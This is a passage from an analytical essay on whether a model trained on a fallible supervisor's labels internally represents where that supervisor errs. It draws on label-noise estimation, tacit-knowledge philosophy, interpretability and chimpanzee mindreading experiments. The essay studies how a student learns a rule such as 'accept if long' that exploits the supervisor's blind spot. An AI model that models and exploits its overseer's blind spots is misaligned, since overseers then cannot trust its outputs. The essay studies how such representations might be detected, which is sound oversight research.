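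Another approach needs only one label per item but requires *anchor points*, which are items whose true answer is certain. If an answer is certainly right, the supervisor's rate of accepting answers like it is its rate of accepting right answers. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) replace single items with the group of items that most reliably receives a given label. They prove that sampling error shrinks with more data but that a bias remains if no group is pure. Suppose a supervisor accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the purest group available is 95% right. The estimated rate of accepting right answers will approach 87% instead of the true 90%, however much data there is.

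### Why a blind spot defeats these methods

Anchor-point methods usually assume that errors depend on the true answer but not on the item's other features. The example breaks this assumption, because the supervisor accepts wrong answers only if they are long. If we applied de Juan and colleagues' procedure to the hundred answers, the groups that most reliably receive each label would consist entirely of accepted answers or entirely of rejected ones, so the procedure would estimate the supervisor's error rate as zero.

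Asking more supervisors doesn't help if they share the blind spot. Three supervisors who all accept every long answer would agree on all 100 answers, accepting 70 and rejecting 30. A model that assumes independent errors would then fit the data perfectly with 70 right answers and three flawless supervisors. Labels from such a supervisor also fail Liu and colleagues' test of informativeness for long answers. The supervisor will accept a long answer whether it is right or wrong, so even three hundred such labels would give no evidence of which it is.

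### Verified answers and second attempts

The surest way to tell the accounts apart is to check some of the answers directly. Each verified answer only halves the number of remaining accounts, so settling on one would require checking all hundred. If we also assume that mistakes follow a pattern, a small sample can tell us much more. If an auditor checks ten of the long answers at random, the chance that all ten are right is about 1 in 4,600. But the auditor has to be able to check long answers, which people may find hard for the same reasons the supervisor does. Verifying short answers, however many, would not rule out the account in which the supervisor is infallible.

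A supervisor who changes can also provide evidence. Suppose it labels the same hundred answers twice, the second time with better tools, and now rejects the 20 wrong long ones. The truth is the same both times, so it cancels when the two sets of labels are multiplied:

*L*₁ × *L*₂ = *C*₁ × *C*₂

The 20 changed labels show where the supervisor's competence changed but not in which direction. The supervisor may have gone from 80% to 100% correct, or from 100% to 80%. If we assume that better tools never make the supervisor worse, we know the direction of change for those 20 labels, but we still don't know whether the other 80 are correct.

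Armstrong and Mindermann work through a comparable case, in which a person behaves normally in some situations, but in others something such as manipulative propaganda or drugs has overridden their behaviour. They pair two planners with two reward functions, which gives four combinations. The change in behaviour rules out only the combination in which the person is fully rational and wants the same thing throughout. The person's wants may really differ between the situations, or they may be the same and something has interfered. Labels have an advantage here, because whether an answer is right does not depend on the state of the person judging it.

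### Models with a separate place for competence

One can also build a system that has to predict the truth and the supervisor's label separately. Models of individual annotators do this by design. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, borrow a method from educational testing, in which the annotators are like pupils taking a test whose answer key has been lost. In the simplest version, the chance that an annotator labels an item correctly depends on the annotator's ability θ and the item's difficulty β:

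P(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − β))

An annotator with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly labeling an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly labeling one of difficulty 2. The procedure starts from the majority vote and alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the abilities and difficulties. On most of six datasets, the abilities it estimated correlated strongly with those the same kind of model estimated when given the true labels.

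Wullschleger and colleagues also trained a classifier jointly with an annotator model. The classifier estimates the probability that each possible answer is the true one, the annotator model uses this to predict what each annotator said, and both are trained to reduce the mismatch with the actual labels. This is close to the two-part student, with each annotator's competence represented explicitly so that it can be read off and compared. The benefit to the classifier was modest, as none of the crowd-learning methods they tested significantly beat training on majority votes in both accuracy (measured by F1 score) and calibration.

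Separating the factors in the design does not by itself determine their values. In the simple model above, swapping right and wrong everywhere and reversing the sign of every ability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged. Wullschleger and colleagues rely on a sensible starting point to avoid this. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019) starts every annotator close to perfect, at about 99.5% accuracy for a yes-or-no task in its code. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) assumes that correct labels predominate. These choices rule out accounts that swap right and wrong, but not the account in which the supervisor never errs.

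Estimates of annotator ability also favor whatever most annotators believe. Suppose two supervisors accept all long answers and a third judges every answer correctly. Scored against the majority vote, the two flawed supervisors would get 100% and the perfect one might get 80%. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that their ability estimates could be biased against annotators who hold valid minority views.

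Other models of individual annotators have no truth variable. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes one family of them that treats disagreement as systematic variation between people instead of noise around a hidden true label. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) train a separate small add-on to a language model for each of four annotators, to reproduce that annotator's labels and explanations. The annotators' patterns were distinct enough that a classifier could identify who wrote a single label and explanation 57% of the time, and 96% of the time when it averaged over groups of 50. A model trained this way can imitate a person's habits without representing whether any answer is right. Unusual annotators seem harder to imitate, though, since Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*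 that models are generally better at predicting annotators who tend to agree with others.

In some tasks, the account of the supervisor as infallible may even be the right one. Chew and colleagues extend their model of labeling errors to subjective questions, such as whether a message is hateful, where each annotator may have their own true answer. Whether a disagreement counts as a mistake then depends on whether one assumes a shared truth, and the labels alone do not require that assumption.

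### Students that already know much of the truth

The strongest objection is that a student already trained on a lot of text may be able to tell which long answers are right before it sees any of the supervisor's labels. The simplest way to fit the labels might then be to leave its existing knowledge alone and learn only where the supervisor departs from it. The infallible account would require the student to treat 20 answers as right when its existing knowledge indicates they are wrong, which would conflict with its other uses of that knowledge.

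This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's point about languages, because pretraining acts somewhat like choosing a programming language in which the truth is already a short expression. Their theorem allows for such a language, but it shows that any preference for the true account has to come from the language, not from the observed behaviour.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that knowledge acquired without labels helps to separate the factors. They estimated error rates for corrupted image labels using features from three networks. In one setting, the estimates were off by an average of 14.5 percentage points with features learned from the noisy labels, 4.4 with features learned from the images alone, and 3.7 with features from a method designed to separate independent aspects of the images. Their theory explains the gain by treating such features as substitutes for extra labels, provided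 that the features are independent of one another given the true answer. But the researchers supplied the estimator that computed the error rates, so the experiment shows that the information is available but not whether a network trained only to match labels would use it this way.

Pretraining may also make other accounts easy to learn. Human text contains many of the mistakes that human supervisors make, so a student may know what people tend to believe about long answers as well as it knows which are right. Even if the objection is correct, it gives more reason to think the student represents the truth than to think it represents the supervisor's competence. A student that knows the truth about every long answer can still fit the labels by learning one exception, "accept if long". It would then reproduce the supervisor's mistakes without representing internally whether the supervisor is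 right.

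## Representation as a separate variable inside the network

The rule student and the two-part student give the same answer to every question, but only the two-part student computes whether its supervisor will be right. Under the separate-variable criterion, therefore, only the two-part student models the supervisor. Philosophers of language debated a very similar case in the 1970s and 1980s, involving grammars instead of students.

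### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two systems of English grammar, one based on Latin and one by the linguist Otto Jespersen, that pick out the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first system, boys at another school learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems *fit* the speech of all the boys because they describe it correctly, but each system *guides* only the half whose speech it helped cause. In Quine's strict sense, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

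A rule can fit behaviour without guiding it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations describe her movements correctly, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance.

Quine was arguing against Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers unconsciously have one particular system of rules in mind, even if a different system would generate the same sentences. This position falls between fitting and guiding. Quine didn't rule it out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. Speakers' judgments about which sentences are well formed can't settle the question, because both systems predict the same judgments. The evidence would have to come from something else that speakers are disposed to do, such as accepting some transformations of a sentence and not others.

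The students are in the same position as the boys. "Accept if long, otherwise check" and "return the truth where the supervisor is right and the opposite where it is wrong" both fit all three students. None of them can state a rule, so in the strict sense no rule guides them. The separate-variable criterion therefore needs the midpoint that Quine doubted, between merely fitting a rule and being guided by it in the strict sense, and it needs evidence other than the labels.

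### A hundred axioms or twenty-one

Gareth Evans defended the middle position in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using a language of one hundred sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. If *a* means John and *F* means bald, then *Fa* means that John is bald. One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for how a name and a predicate combine. Both theories assign the same meanings to all the sentences.

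Evans took the theories to describe different dispositions. On the account that Wright (1986) summarises, the axioms describe speakers' dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, not the contents of their beliefs. The right theory depends on the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that underlie those dispositions. A speaker with a hundred separate dispositions could forget what *Fa* means and still understand every other sentence about John. A speaker with one disposition per word who forgot what *a* means would no longer understand any of the ten sentences that contain it. How people learn and lose a language can therefore provide the evidence that Quine asked for.

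Martin Davies generalised this into the mirror constraint, which requires the causal structure inside the speaker to mirror the structure of the theory. He later applied the idea to neural networks, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies his account to language models. The account's main condition is *causal systematicity*, which means that when several input-output pairs share a pattern, a single mechanism inside the system must produce all the outputs. A network that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris should use one mechanism for every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. A network that has memorised the answer to each question separately has no such mechanism, even if it gives the same answers.

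Interventions can tell these networks apart. If a researcher changes a shared mechanism, every output that depends on it changes, whereas a change to one memorised item affects only that item. The same method works on the students. Suppose a researcher can overwrite one internal state in each of them:

| Student | Change | Labels that change | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Overwrite one stored label | 1 | 79% or 81% |
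| Rule | Treat every answer as short | 20 | 100% |
| Rule | Treat every answer as long | 30 | 50% |
| Two-part | Set competence to 1 everywhere | 20 | 100% |
| Two-part | Set competence to 0 everywhere | 80 | 0% |

(The second row assumes that the rule student's check also works on long answers.) The table student, like a speaker with a hundred axioms, has no shared mechanism. The other two students do, but setting the rule student to "short" has the same effect as setting the two-part student to "competent", so that intervention cannot distinguish them. Setting them to "long" and "will misjudge" can. The rule student then accepts every answer, while the two-part student accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Their labels therefore differ only on right answers, which the rule student accepts with or without the intervention.

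### A definition of a world model

A researcher studying a real network doesn't know in advance which state to overwrite or what that state represents. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition for this situation. Under that definition, perfect performance is not enough, since a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe.

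They start by *factoring* the network, which means splitting its computation into two stages. The first stage, *f*₁, turns the input *x* into an internal state, and the second, *f*₂, turns that state into the output. The input comes from observing a world *w*. A function φ gives a simplified description of the world, and a *readout* *g* extracts a description from the internal state. The network contains a world model if the two descriptions agree:

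*g*(*f*₁(*x*)) = φ(*w*)

Both φ and *g* have to be simple. A very complicated readout could do the computation itself, so its success would show little about the network. A common choice for *g* is a *linear* readout, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state. For φ, "simple" may mean that a person can understand the description.

Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that other researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Here the world is the reviewer's state of mind, φ is a human judgment of sentiment, and *g* returns the value of that neuron.

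Three further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the input gives the same description. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of facts such as which city is the capital of which country, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't show that it is learned in this sense. One check is to replace *f*₁ with a random function and see whether a readout does just as well.

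A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function of the network's output gives the same description. Finding sentiment represented inside a network is unsurprising if the network's task is to report sentiment.

A world model is *causal* if the description determines some aspect of the output that varies, and *causally complete* if it determines the whole output. When researchers fixed the sentiment neuron at 0, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at 1, it wrote positive ones. The neuron determines the tone but not the next character, so the model is causal but not causally complete.

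### The students under this definition

The supervisor's label is the first candidate for a separate variable, since every student must compute it. It does not meet the "emergent" condition because it is the network's output. If it did, every network that fits its supervisor would count as modeling the supervisor, and the separate-variable criterion would be no stricter than the encoding criterion.

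The rule student also has a state for whether the answer is long, but whether that state meets the "learned" condition depends on how the researcher presents the answers to the student. If the input has one position for each word and leaves unused positions empty, the state fails, because counting the filled positions and applying a simple threshold is enough to identify a long answer. The state could pass if length were harder to read from the input, as it would be in a photograph of a handwritten page.

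The two-part student's competence variable does better because it is both learned and emergent. Reading it from the input would require knowing which long answers are right, which presumably no simple function of the words can determine. It can't be read from the output, because the accepted answers include both correctly labeled and mislabeled ones.

Whether the representation is causal depends on whether the variable is competence alone or competence together with the truth. Competence alone does not determine any aspect of the label, since the student accepts 50 and rejects 30 of the 80 answers with *c* = 1. Competence and the truth together determine the label completely, so the pair passes all the conditions.

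The table student also meets every condition except "learned". Suppose it has one internal slot per item, and each item switches on its own slot. A linear readout can then assign any value to any item, including its competence, and the slot determines the label. But the student almost certainly fails the "learned" condition, because the input for a long text contains far more than a hundred numbers, so a weighted sum of the input can fit any pattern over a hundred items just as well. A researcher can also detect the table student by fitting the readout on 80 items and testing it on the other 20, since the fit would give the readout no information about their slots.

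A harder case is the student that already knows the truth and learns only the exception "accept if long". This *exception student* has no state for competence, but a linear classifier can still recover competence from it, by subtracting length (1 for long, 0 for short) from truth:

| Answers | Truth − length | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 1 | 1 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Long, right | 0 | 1 |
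| Long, wrong | −1 | 0 |

Any threshold between −1 and 0 separates the twenty mislabeled answers from the rest. The description "truth and competence" is learned and emergent, and it determines the exception student's label, so this student passes every condition that the two-part student passes. A classifier trained on a student's internal states may therefore predict the supervisor's mistakes using only truth and length.

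Setting competence to 0 in the two-part student while leaving truth at 1 makes it reject a right answer. No setting of truth and length makes the exception student do that. Competence is not a separate variable in the exception student, because one cannot change it independently of truth.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes this requirement of independent change precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models, sets of variables in which each variable's value follows from the values of others. An intervention overrides a variable, for example by fixing its value. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions.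 The network implements the algorithm if

τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*))

for every permitted intervention *i*, where *L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

The two-part student's algorithm has a variable for truth, a variable for competence and a rule that accepts an answer when the two are equal. To test for this algorithm, a researcher could run a student on a long wrong answer, record the state that supposedly represents competence, and insert that state while the student grades a short right answer. The algorithm predicts that the student will now reject the short answer, and the two-part student would. In the exception student, the inserted state could only represent that the answer is long, and the student would still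 accept.

Real networks rarely have one neuron per variable. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers could not find the algorithm's variables in any set of individual neurons, but found them after rotating the coordinates of a layer, a linear operation. The definition therefore allows the network to be redescribed in some ways before it is matched to the algorithm.

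### When almost any network contains the variable

The criterion's weak point is deciding how much re-description to allow. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if re-description is unlimited and the steps between layers lose almost no information, every sufficiently large network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it. If the theorem applied to the rule student, the student would implement the two-part algorithm, and one could find competence inside it. The separate-variable criterion would then be no different from the encoding criterion.

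A re-description of a circuit can include a variable that the circuit never computes. Suppose a system for the two-pairs task computes whether the first pair matches, and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but a researcher can infer this by comparing the two results and treat it as a variable. To change that variable, the researcher has to rewire parts of the circuit, replacing one function with another.

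When a researcher works out competence by comparing a student's label with the truth, competence exists as a variable only in that comparison. Geiger and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem has a similar weakness, because it guarantees an internal structure without restricting the map that reveals it.

One reply is to permit only linear maps. This restriction may be more than a convenience, because a later layer can easily use linearly readable information. Geiger and colleagues also know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable with a non-linear form. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, with a vector's direction giving the symbol and its size giving the position. Banning non-linear maps would mean denying that these networks have variables they evidently use. A linear readout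 can also be too permissive, as the exception student shows.

Geiger and colleagues reply differently. They accept that an unrestricted map gives real control over the network, and so that the network implements the algorithm in a weak sense. But they argue that such a map usually lacks explanatory value, because it does not predict what the network will do on inputs outside the set used to construct it. Sutter and colleagues found the required maps very hard to learn in practice, even with multi-layered networks, although the theorem guaranteed that they exist.

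This makes the dispute testable. A researcher could find the competence variable using answers about history, then change it while the student grades answers about chemistry. If the predicted labels change accordingly, the variable belongs to the student. If the researcher has to construct a new map for each subject, the researcher is supplying the model. The reply seems right, but it makes the separate-variable criterion depend partly on which new inputs one cares about. The encoding criterion similarly depended on what the reader already knew.

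### Whether the state means "long" or "the supervisor will miss this"

Even if a state is separate and affects the output, researchers still have to establish what it represents. Among the hundred answers, the rule student's length state is active on exactly those the supervisor cannot judge. It could represent "this answer is long" or "the supervisor will miss mistakes here", and the labels support both descriptions equally well.

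Geiger and colleagues list three tests for whether a state represents a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to be wrong about the property. The first two tests do not settle whether the length state represents the answer's length or the supervisor's blind spot, because it carries perfect information about both and the student uses it to accept the answer either way.

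We can distinguish the two descriptions of the student's length state by asking when the state would be wrong under each. Suppose the supervisor gets better tools and can now judge long answers, but the state still comes on for each of them. If the state means "long", it is correct, and the student's rule is out of date. If it means "the supervisor will miss mistakes here", it is now false. For a short answer in a notation the supervisor cannot read, the state stays off, which is correct if it means "long" but wrong if it means "the supervisor will miss mistakes here".

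We can choose between these descriptions by looking at what causes the state, but not from the hundred labels alone. The length state responds only to the number of words, so "long" is the better description. A state that switched off once the student had evidence of the supervisor's new tools, and switched on for the unreadable notation, would be tracking the supervisor.

The test is harder to interpret when a state tracks the supervisor's mistakes on all but one answer. One could say that the state misrepresents the supervisor on that answer, or that it perfectly represents a slightly different property that excludes that answer. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation is possible only if one sometimes prefers a simpler account to a more accurate one. They suggest that the simpler account may be preferable because it predicts new behaviour better.

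Evans set a stricter standard for belief, using an example that Wright also discusses. A rat may learn to avoid a poisoned food without believing that the food is poisonous. A person who believes it is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend about it, or feed it to an enemy, because a belief can serve many purposes. By this standard, the length state is like the rat's aversion, because its only effect is to accept the answer. The two-part student's competence variable isn't a belief either, since it only determines whether the student reverses the truth. A state with the content "the supervisor will miss this" would more plausibly be a belief if the student could also use it to request a second opinion or to choose where to put a mistake.

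Davies's account does not require this much. He called what a network might have "tacit knowledge", and Budding explicitly leaves open whether it counts as knowledge in a fuller sense. The separate-variable criterion can also require less than belief, since a state can represent competence without the network believing anything about it.

### Spread-out and partial variables

Davies doubted that neural networks could satisfy his conditions. Networks represent the same thing slightly differently in different contexts, so "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" may share no pattern of activity for "coffee". He argued that without a shared pattern, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles both. By the same argument, a student might respond to the supervisor's weakness one way in essays and another way in proofs, without any single state for "the supervisor will be wrong".

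Budding replies that the account doesn't need an identical pattern. Language models map similar inputs to nearby points, and that may be enough for the same mechanism to process them. As evidence, Budding cites 2022 experiments in which Meng and colleagues found where a model stored a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and edited it there. After they changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model also gave other answers that fit the new location, such as that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and it concerns isolated facts, not another agent's reliability.

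A network may also represent a variable only partially. Li and colleagues expect few networks to satisfy their equations exactly, so they accept good approximations. For example, a network trained on the board game Othello appears to represent the board internally, but it also relies on brittle shortcuts. They would treat an approximate match as evidence of a world model that explains only part of the behaviour. They also allow local world models, which work only for some inputs, and speculate that researchers will find only these in general-purpose systems. A student might thus have a competence variable for arithmetic answers but not for essays.

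The separate-variable criterion then becomes a matter of degree, as the encoding criterion did when its defenders had to deal with the lookup table. But the encoding criterion measures how much of the supervisor one can recover from the labels, while the separate-variable criterion measures how much of the student's labeling is mediated by a state that represents competence.

### Skills that lose their variable

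People often begin a skill by thinking through each step and later perform it without thinking. Similarly, a student model could compute whether the supervisor will be right early in training, and later respond directly to the features that predict the label, with no separate variable for the supervisor's competence. Its behaviour might not change. It seems odd to say that the student stopped modeling its supervisor just because it became more efficient.

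An experiment by Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, bears on what training does to an intermediate quantity. In the task, each board contains four records that place weights in five slots. The chances for the next board depend on the total weight in slot 1 and on a hidden mode that earlier boards have set. The correct totals and probabilities are known exactly, so Tsiokos could train small networks to predict the next board and check what they had learned about the totals. The study separates "knowing" a total into five achievements:

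| Achievement | In the experiment | For a student and its supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | A simple classifier can read the totals from internal states | A researcher can read the supervisor's competence from the student's internal states |
| Computation | The network produces the totals exactly | The student works out correctly which labels will be wrong |
| Access | The totals reach the part that makes the prediction | The student's label depends on what it worked out |
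| Preservation | The totals stay exact during further training | The variable survives more training on labels |
| Reliable prediction | The prediction is right even on unusual sequences | The student fits the supervisor even on unusual answers |

Networks trained only on the final prediction learned to represent what the prediction needed. A linear classifier could read the slot-1 total on 26–37% of new boards before training and on 97–98% afterwards. For the four slots that the prediction never uses, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. Tsiokos interprets the fall as reduced readability and does not claim that the information is gone. By analogy, training a student only on labels would make length easy to read and the truth about long answers harder to read, since the labels never depend on that truth. This extrapolates from networks of about 40,000 parameters, with only three training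 runs in each condition.

Some networks also learned to report the totals, but the reports were not an input to their predictions. In three runs, these networks made errors on 331, 725 and 637 of the 24,435 possible boards. When Tsiokos connected the reports to the prediction, the errors fell to 117, 43 and 39. Similarly, a student could contain an accurate variable for its supervisor's competence that has no effect on its labels. Such a student would fail the separate-variable criterion even though a classifier could read the variable.

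The preservation result comes closest to the worry about practised skills. Tsiokos took networks that computed the totals perfectly and continued training them on the prediction alone. After one training step, the networks were still exact on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 short sequences of records. When Tsiokos stopped this training from affecting the part that computed the totals, all 1,555 stayed exact. So training on the final output can quickly damage a correct intermediate computation. The objection supposes that a network can lose the computation and keep its behaviour, which the experiment does not show.

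A defender of the separate-variable criterion can accept that the variable would disappear. The criterion concerns how a student labels an answer at a given time, so a student that has lost the variable no longer models its supervisor in this sense, although it once did and its labels still show the effects. This verdict sounds less odd given what a researcher could do with each student. While the variable exists, the researcher can correct all twenty mistakes by changing one state, but afterwards there may be no such state to change.

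Finding the variable does not show that the network can build a new representation. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes two systems that have the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so they answer every question about the map identically. When both receive complete reports about a different set of connections between the places, one system draws a new map and the other keeps the old one. Questions about the original map could not have revealed this difference, because using a map and making one are separate abilities.

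Two students could both model one supervisor, but only one of them might be able to learn to model another. Both could represent their supervisor's competence with the same variable, which marks long answers as the ones the supervisor gets wrong. They could also use that variable in the same way and respond identically to every intervention on it. If a new supervisor's blind spot is answers that contain tables, one student might learn this from the new labels and update its variable, while the other continues to treat long answers as the ones its supervisor gets wrong.

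## Behavioural tests for a hidden variable

Overwriting an internal state requires access to the network and some idea of where the state is. Animal psychologists usually have neither, and since the 1970s they have argued about whether behaviour alone can distinguish a chimpanzee that represents what others see and know from one that only follows rules about visible cues. They call the first ability *mindreading* (or "theory of mind") and the second *behaviour-reading*. The chimpanzee corresponds to the student, the individual it watches to the supervisor, and what that individual can see to what the supervisor can check.

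### A rule for every success

Dominant chimpanzees usually take all the food they can see. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, used this to test what subordinates know about a rival's view. A dominant and a subordinate started on opposite sides of a room, with some of the food behind a barrier so that only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates went for the hidden food much more often than the food both could see, even when a head start forced them to choose before the dominant came in.

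Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested whether chimpanzees take account of what a rival has seen, as well as what it can currently see. An experimenter hid fruit behind one of two barriers while a subordinate chimpanzee watched. The dominant rival either watched too, had its door shut, or saw the fruit hidden but not its later move to the other barrier. The dominant's door was shut when the subordinate chose, so the subordinate could not use the rival's behaviour at that moment as a cue. Nine subordinates competed in 33 pairings. Both when the dominant had missed the hiding and when it had missed only the move, eight of the nine got more fruit than when it had seen where the fruit ended up, and the ninth did equally well either way.

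In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched the fruit being hidden with one that had not. Seven of the eight subordinates got more fruit against the newcomer, and none got less. In a third experiment, the researchers hid two pieces of fruit and let the dominant see only one of them being hidden. Subordinates did not reliably prefer the other piece, which Hare and colleagues put down to the change in the kind of competition. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, also found that success depends on the space in which the animals compete.

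Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that no experiment of this kind can show mindreading. A chimpanzee cannot perceive what a rival knows, so it has to infer this from something visible, such as where the rival was and which way it faced. A rule that goes straight from those visible facts to the rival's likely behaviour leads to the same choice. Here the rule could be "leave the food alone if this rival was present and facing it when it was put there". Replacing the rival doesn't rule this out, because the rule can specify which rival was there. Povinelli and Vonk allow that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour and don't only memorise links between a stimulus and a response. But they claim that a rule about behaviour could explain any success that mindreading could explain.

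The rule student raises the same difficulty, since it gets from the answers to the labels without inferring the supervisor's competence.

### Twenty links or nine

Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, points out that mindreading has to be a special kind of behaviour-reading, because people can observe only behaviour and its surroundings. Whiten proposes that it is special because it uses an *intervening variable*, an internal state that many different cues can set and that many different responses depend on.

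Suppose four cues indicate that a rival has seen the food, and five responses depend on whether it has. An animal that links each cue directly to each response needs 4 × 5 = 20 links. If all the cues feed one internal state and that state feeds all the responses, 4 + 5 = 9 links are enough.

| Cues | Responses | Direct links | Links through one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
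| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The last row describes a student trained only on labels. Many features of an answer might indicate that the supervisor will misjudge it, but the student uses them only to choose a label. Connecting the features to the label through a competence variable therefore takes one more link than connecting them directly. The variable can reduce the number of links only when the student has several uses for the supervisor's competence.

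Both sides in the chimpanzee debate appeal to simplicity. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, complain that explanations by behavioural rules are patchy and ad hoc, and that there is rarely any evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) cites Fletcher and Carruthers, who found that one such explanation needed at least nine separate rules to cover the experiments. Povinelli and Vonk argue that a mindreader must represent mental states as well as behaviour, so it has one more kind of representation than a behaviour-reader. Which hypothesis is simpler therefore depends on whether one counts rules or kinds of representation.

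Even if the number of links were agreed, it would not prove that the animal has the hidden variable. Akaike's criterion, a common rule for choosing between statistical models, rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for every adjustable parameter. If each link counts as one parameter, the direct model has eleven more than the model with a variable. It scores better only if it makes the observed behaviour more than *e*¹¹, or about 60,000, times as probable. But the criterion estimates which model will predict new behaviour better. The animal could still have the twenty links, since neither evolution nor training has to produce the wiring with the fewest links.

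*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) makes a related point about a language like Evans's but with only four sentences. A list is probably the most efficient way to store the language, but only an analysis into names and a relation explains why every speaker knows all four sentences and never just three.

### Correlated choices

Sober (1998), in *Black box inference*, proposes an empirical test between a model with an intervening variable and a model without one, and applies it to chimpanzee theory of mind. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, discusses a later version of the test from Sober's 2015 book. This version combines two tasks in which chimpanzees steal food from a person. In one they can reach through an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and in the other they can open a quiet or a noisy trapdoor. If a single state, such as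 a belief about what the person will notice, causes both choices, an animal that chooses well in one task should be more likely to choose well in the other. If two unrelated rules cause them, the two choices should be independent once the stimuli are fixed. Philosophers then say that the stimuli *screen off* the choices from each other.

Suppose the state is active half the time. When it is active, the animal chooses well 90% of the time in each task. Otherwise it guesses and chooses well 50% of the time. Overall, it chooses well in 70% of tunnel trials and 70% of trapdoor trials. Unrelated rules with the same success rates would succeed in both tasks 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. With the shared state, the animal succeeds in both 0.5 × 81% + 0.5 × 25% = 53% of the time.

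The excess shrinks quickly as the animals' preferences weaken, and in the original tunnel experiment the chimpanzees chose the opaque tunnel only about 57% of the time. If both tasks had that success rate and the animal guessed whenever the state was inactive, the excess would be about half a percentage point, and distinguishing it from chance would take about 10,000 paired trials.

Andrews's more basic objection is that a behaviour-reader could also connect the two tasks, through a concept such as *detection*, which doesn't require a mind (litmus paper detects acid). An animal that has learned to avoid being detected would prefer both the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor. The correlation would then show that something unites the two choices, but not that this is a belief about another mind.

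The correlation test is also hard to apply to students, because it needs the hidden state to vary while the stimuli stay the same. A trained network normally gives the same label whenever it receives the same answer. If its competence variable depends only on the answer, fixing the answer also fixes the variable, which leaves no correlation to find. A researcher could instead train many students from different random starting points and check whether those that do well on one task also do well on another. But the same pattern would appear if some students had learned more overall.

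### Carrying experience over to someone else

Another way to test for mindreading is to use a cue whose meaning the animal can learn only from its own experience. Heyes proposed such a test, later called the goggles test, in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998). In Povinelli and Vonk's version, a chimpanzee puts a red bucket over its head and sees nothing, then puts on a blue one and can still see. It later meets two people wearing the buckets and can beg from either. The color is arbitrary, and the animal has never watched anyone else behave while wearing either bucket. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would accept that it represents that person as seeing.

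In the first of two variants in *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015), 25 chimpanzees learned whether a face mask was opaque or see-through, then watched a person wearing such a mask turn to look at something. The chimpanzees followed the person's gaze in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. By contrast, 18-month-old infants had followed a blindfolded person's gaze more often if their own blindfold had been see-through.

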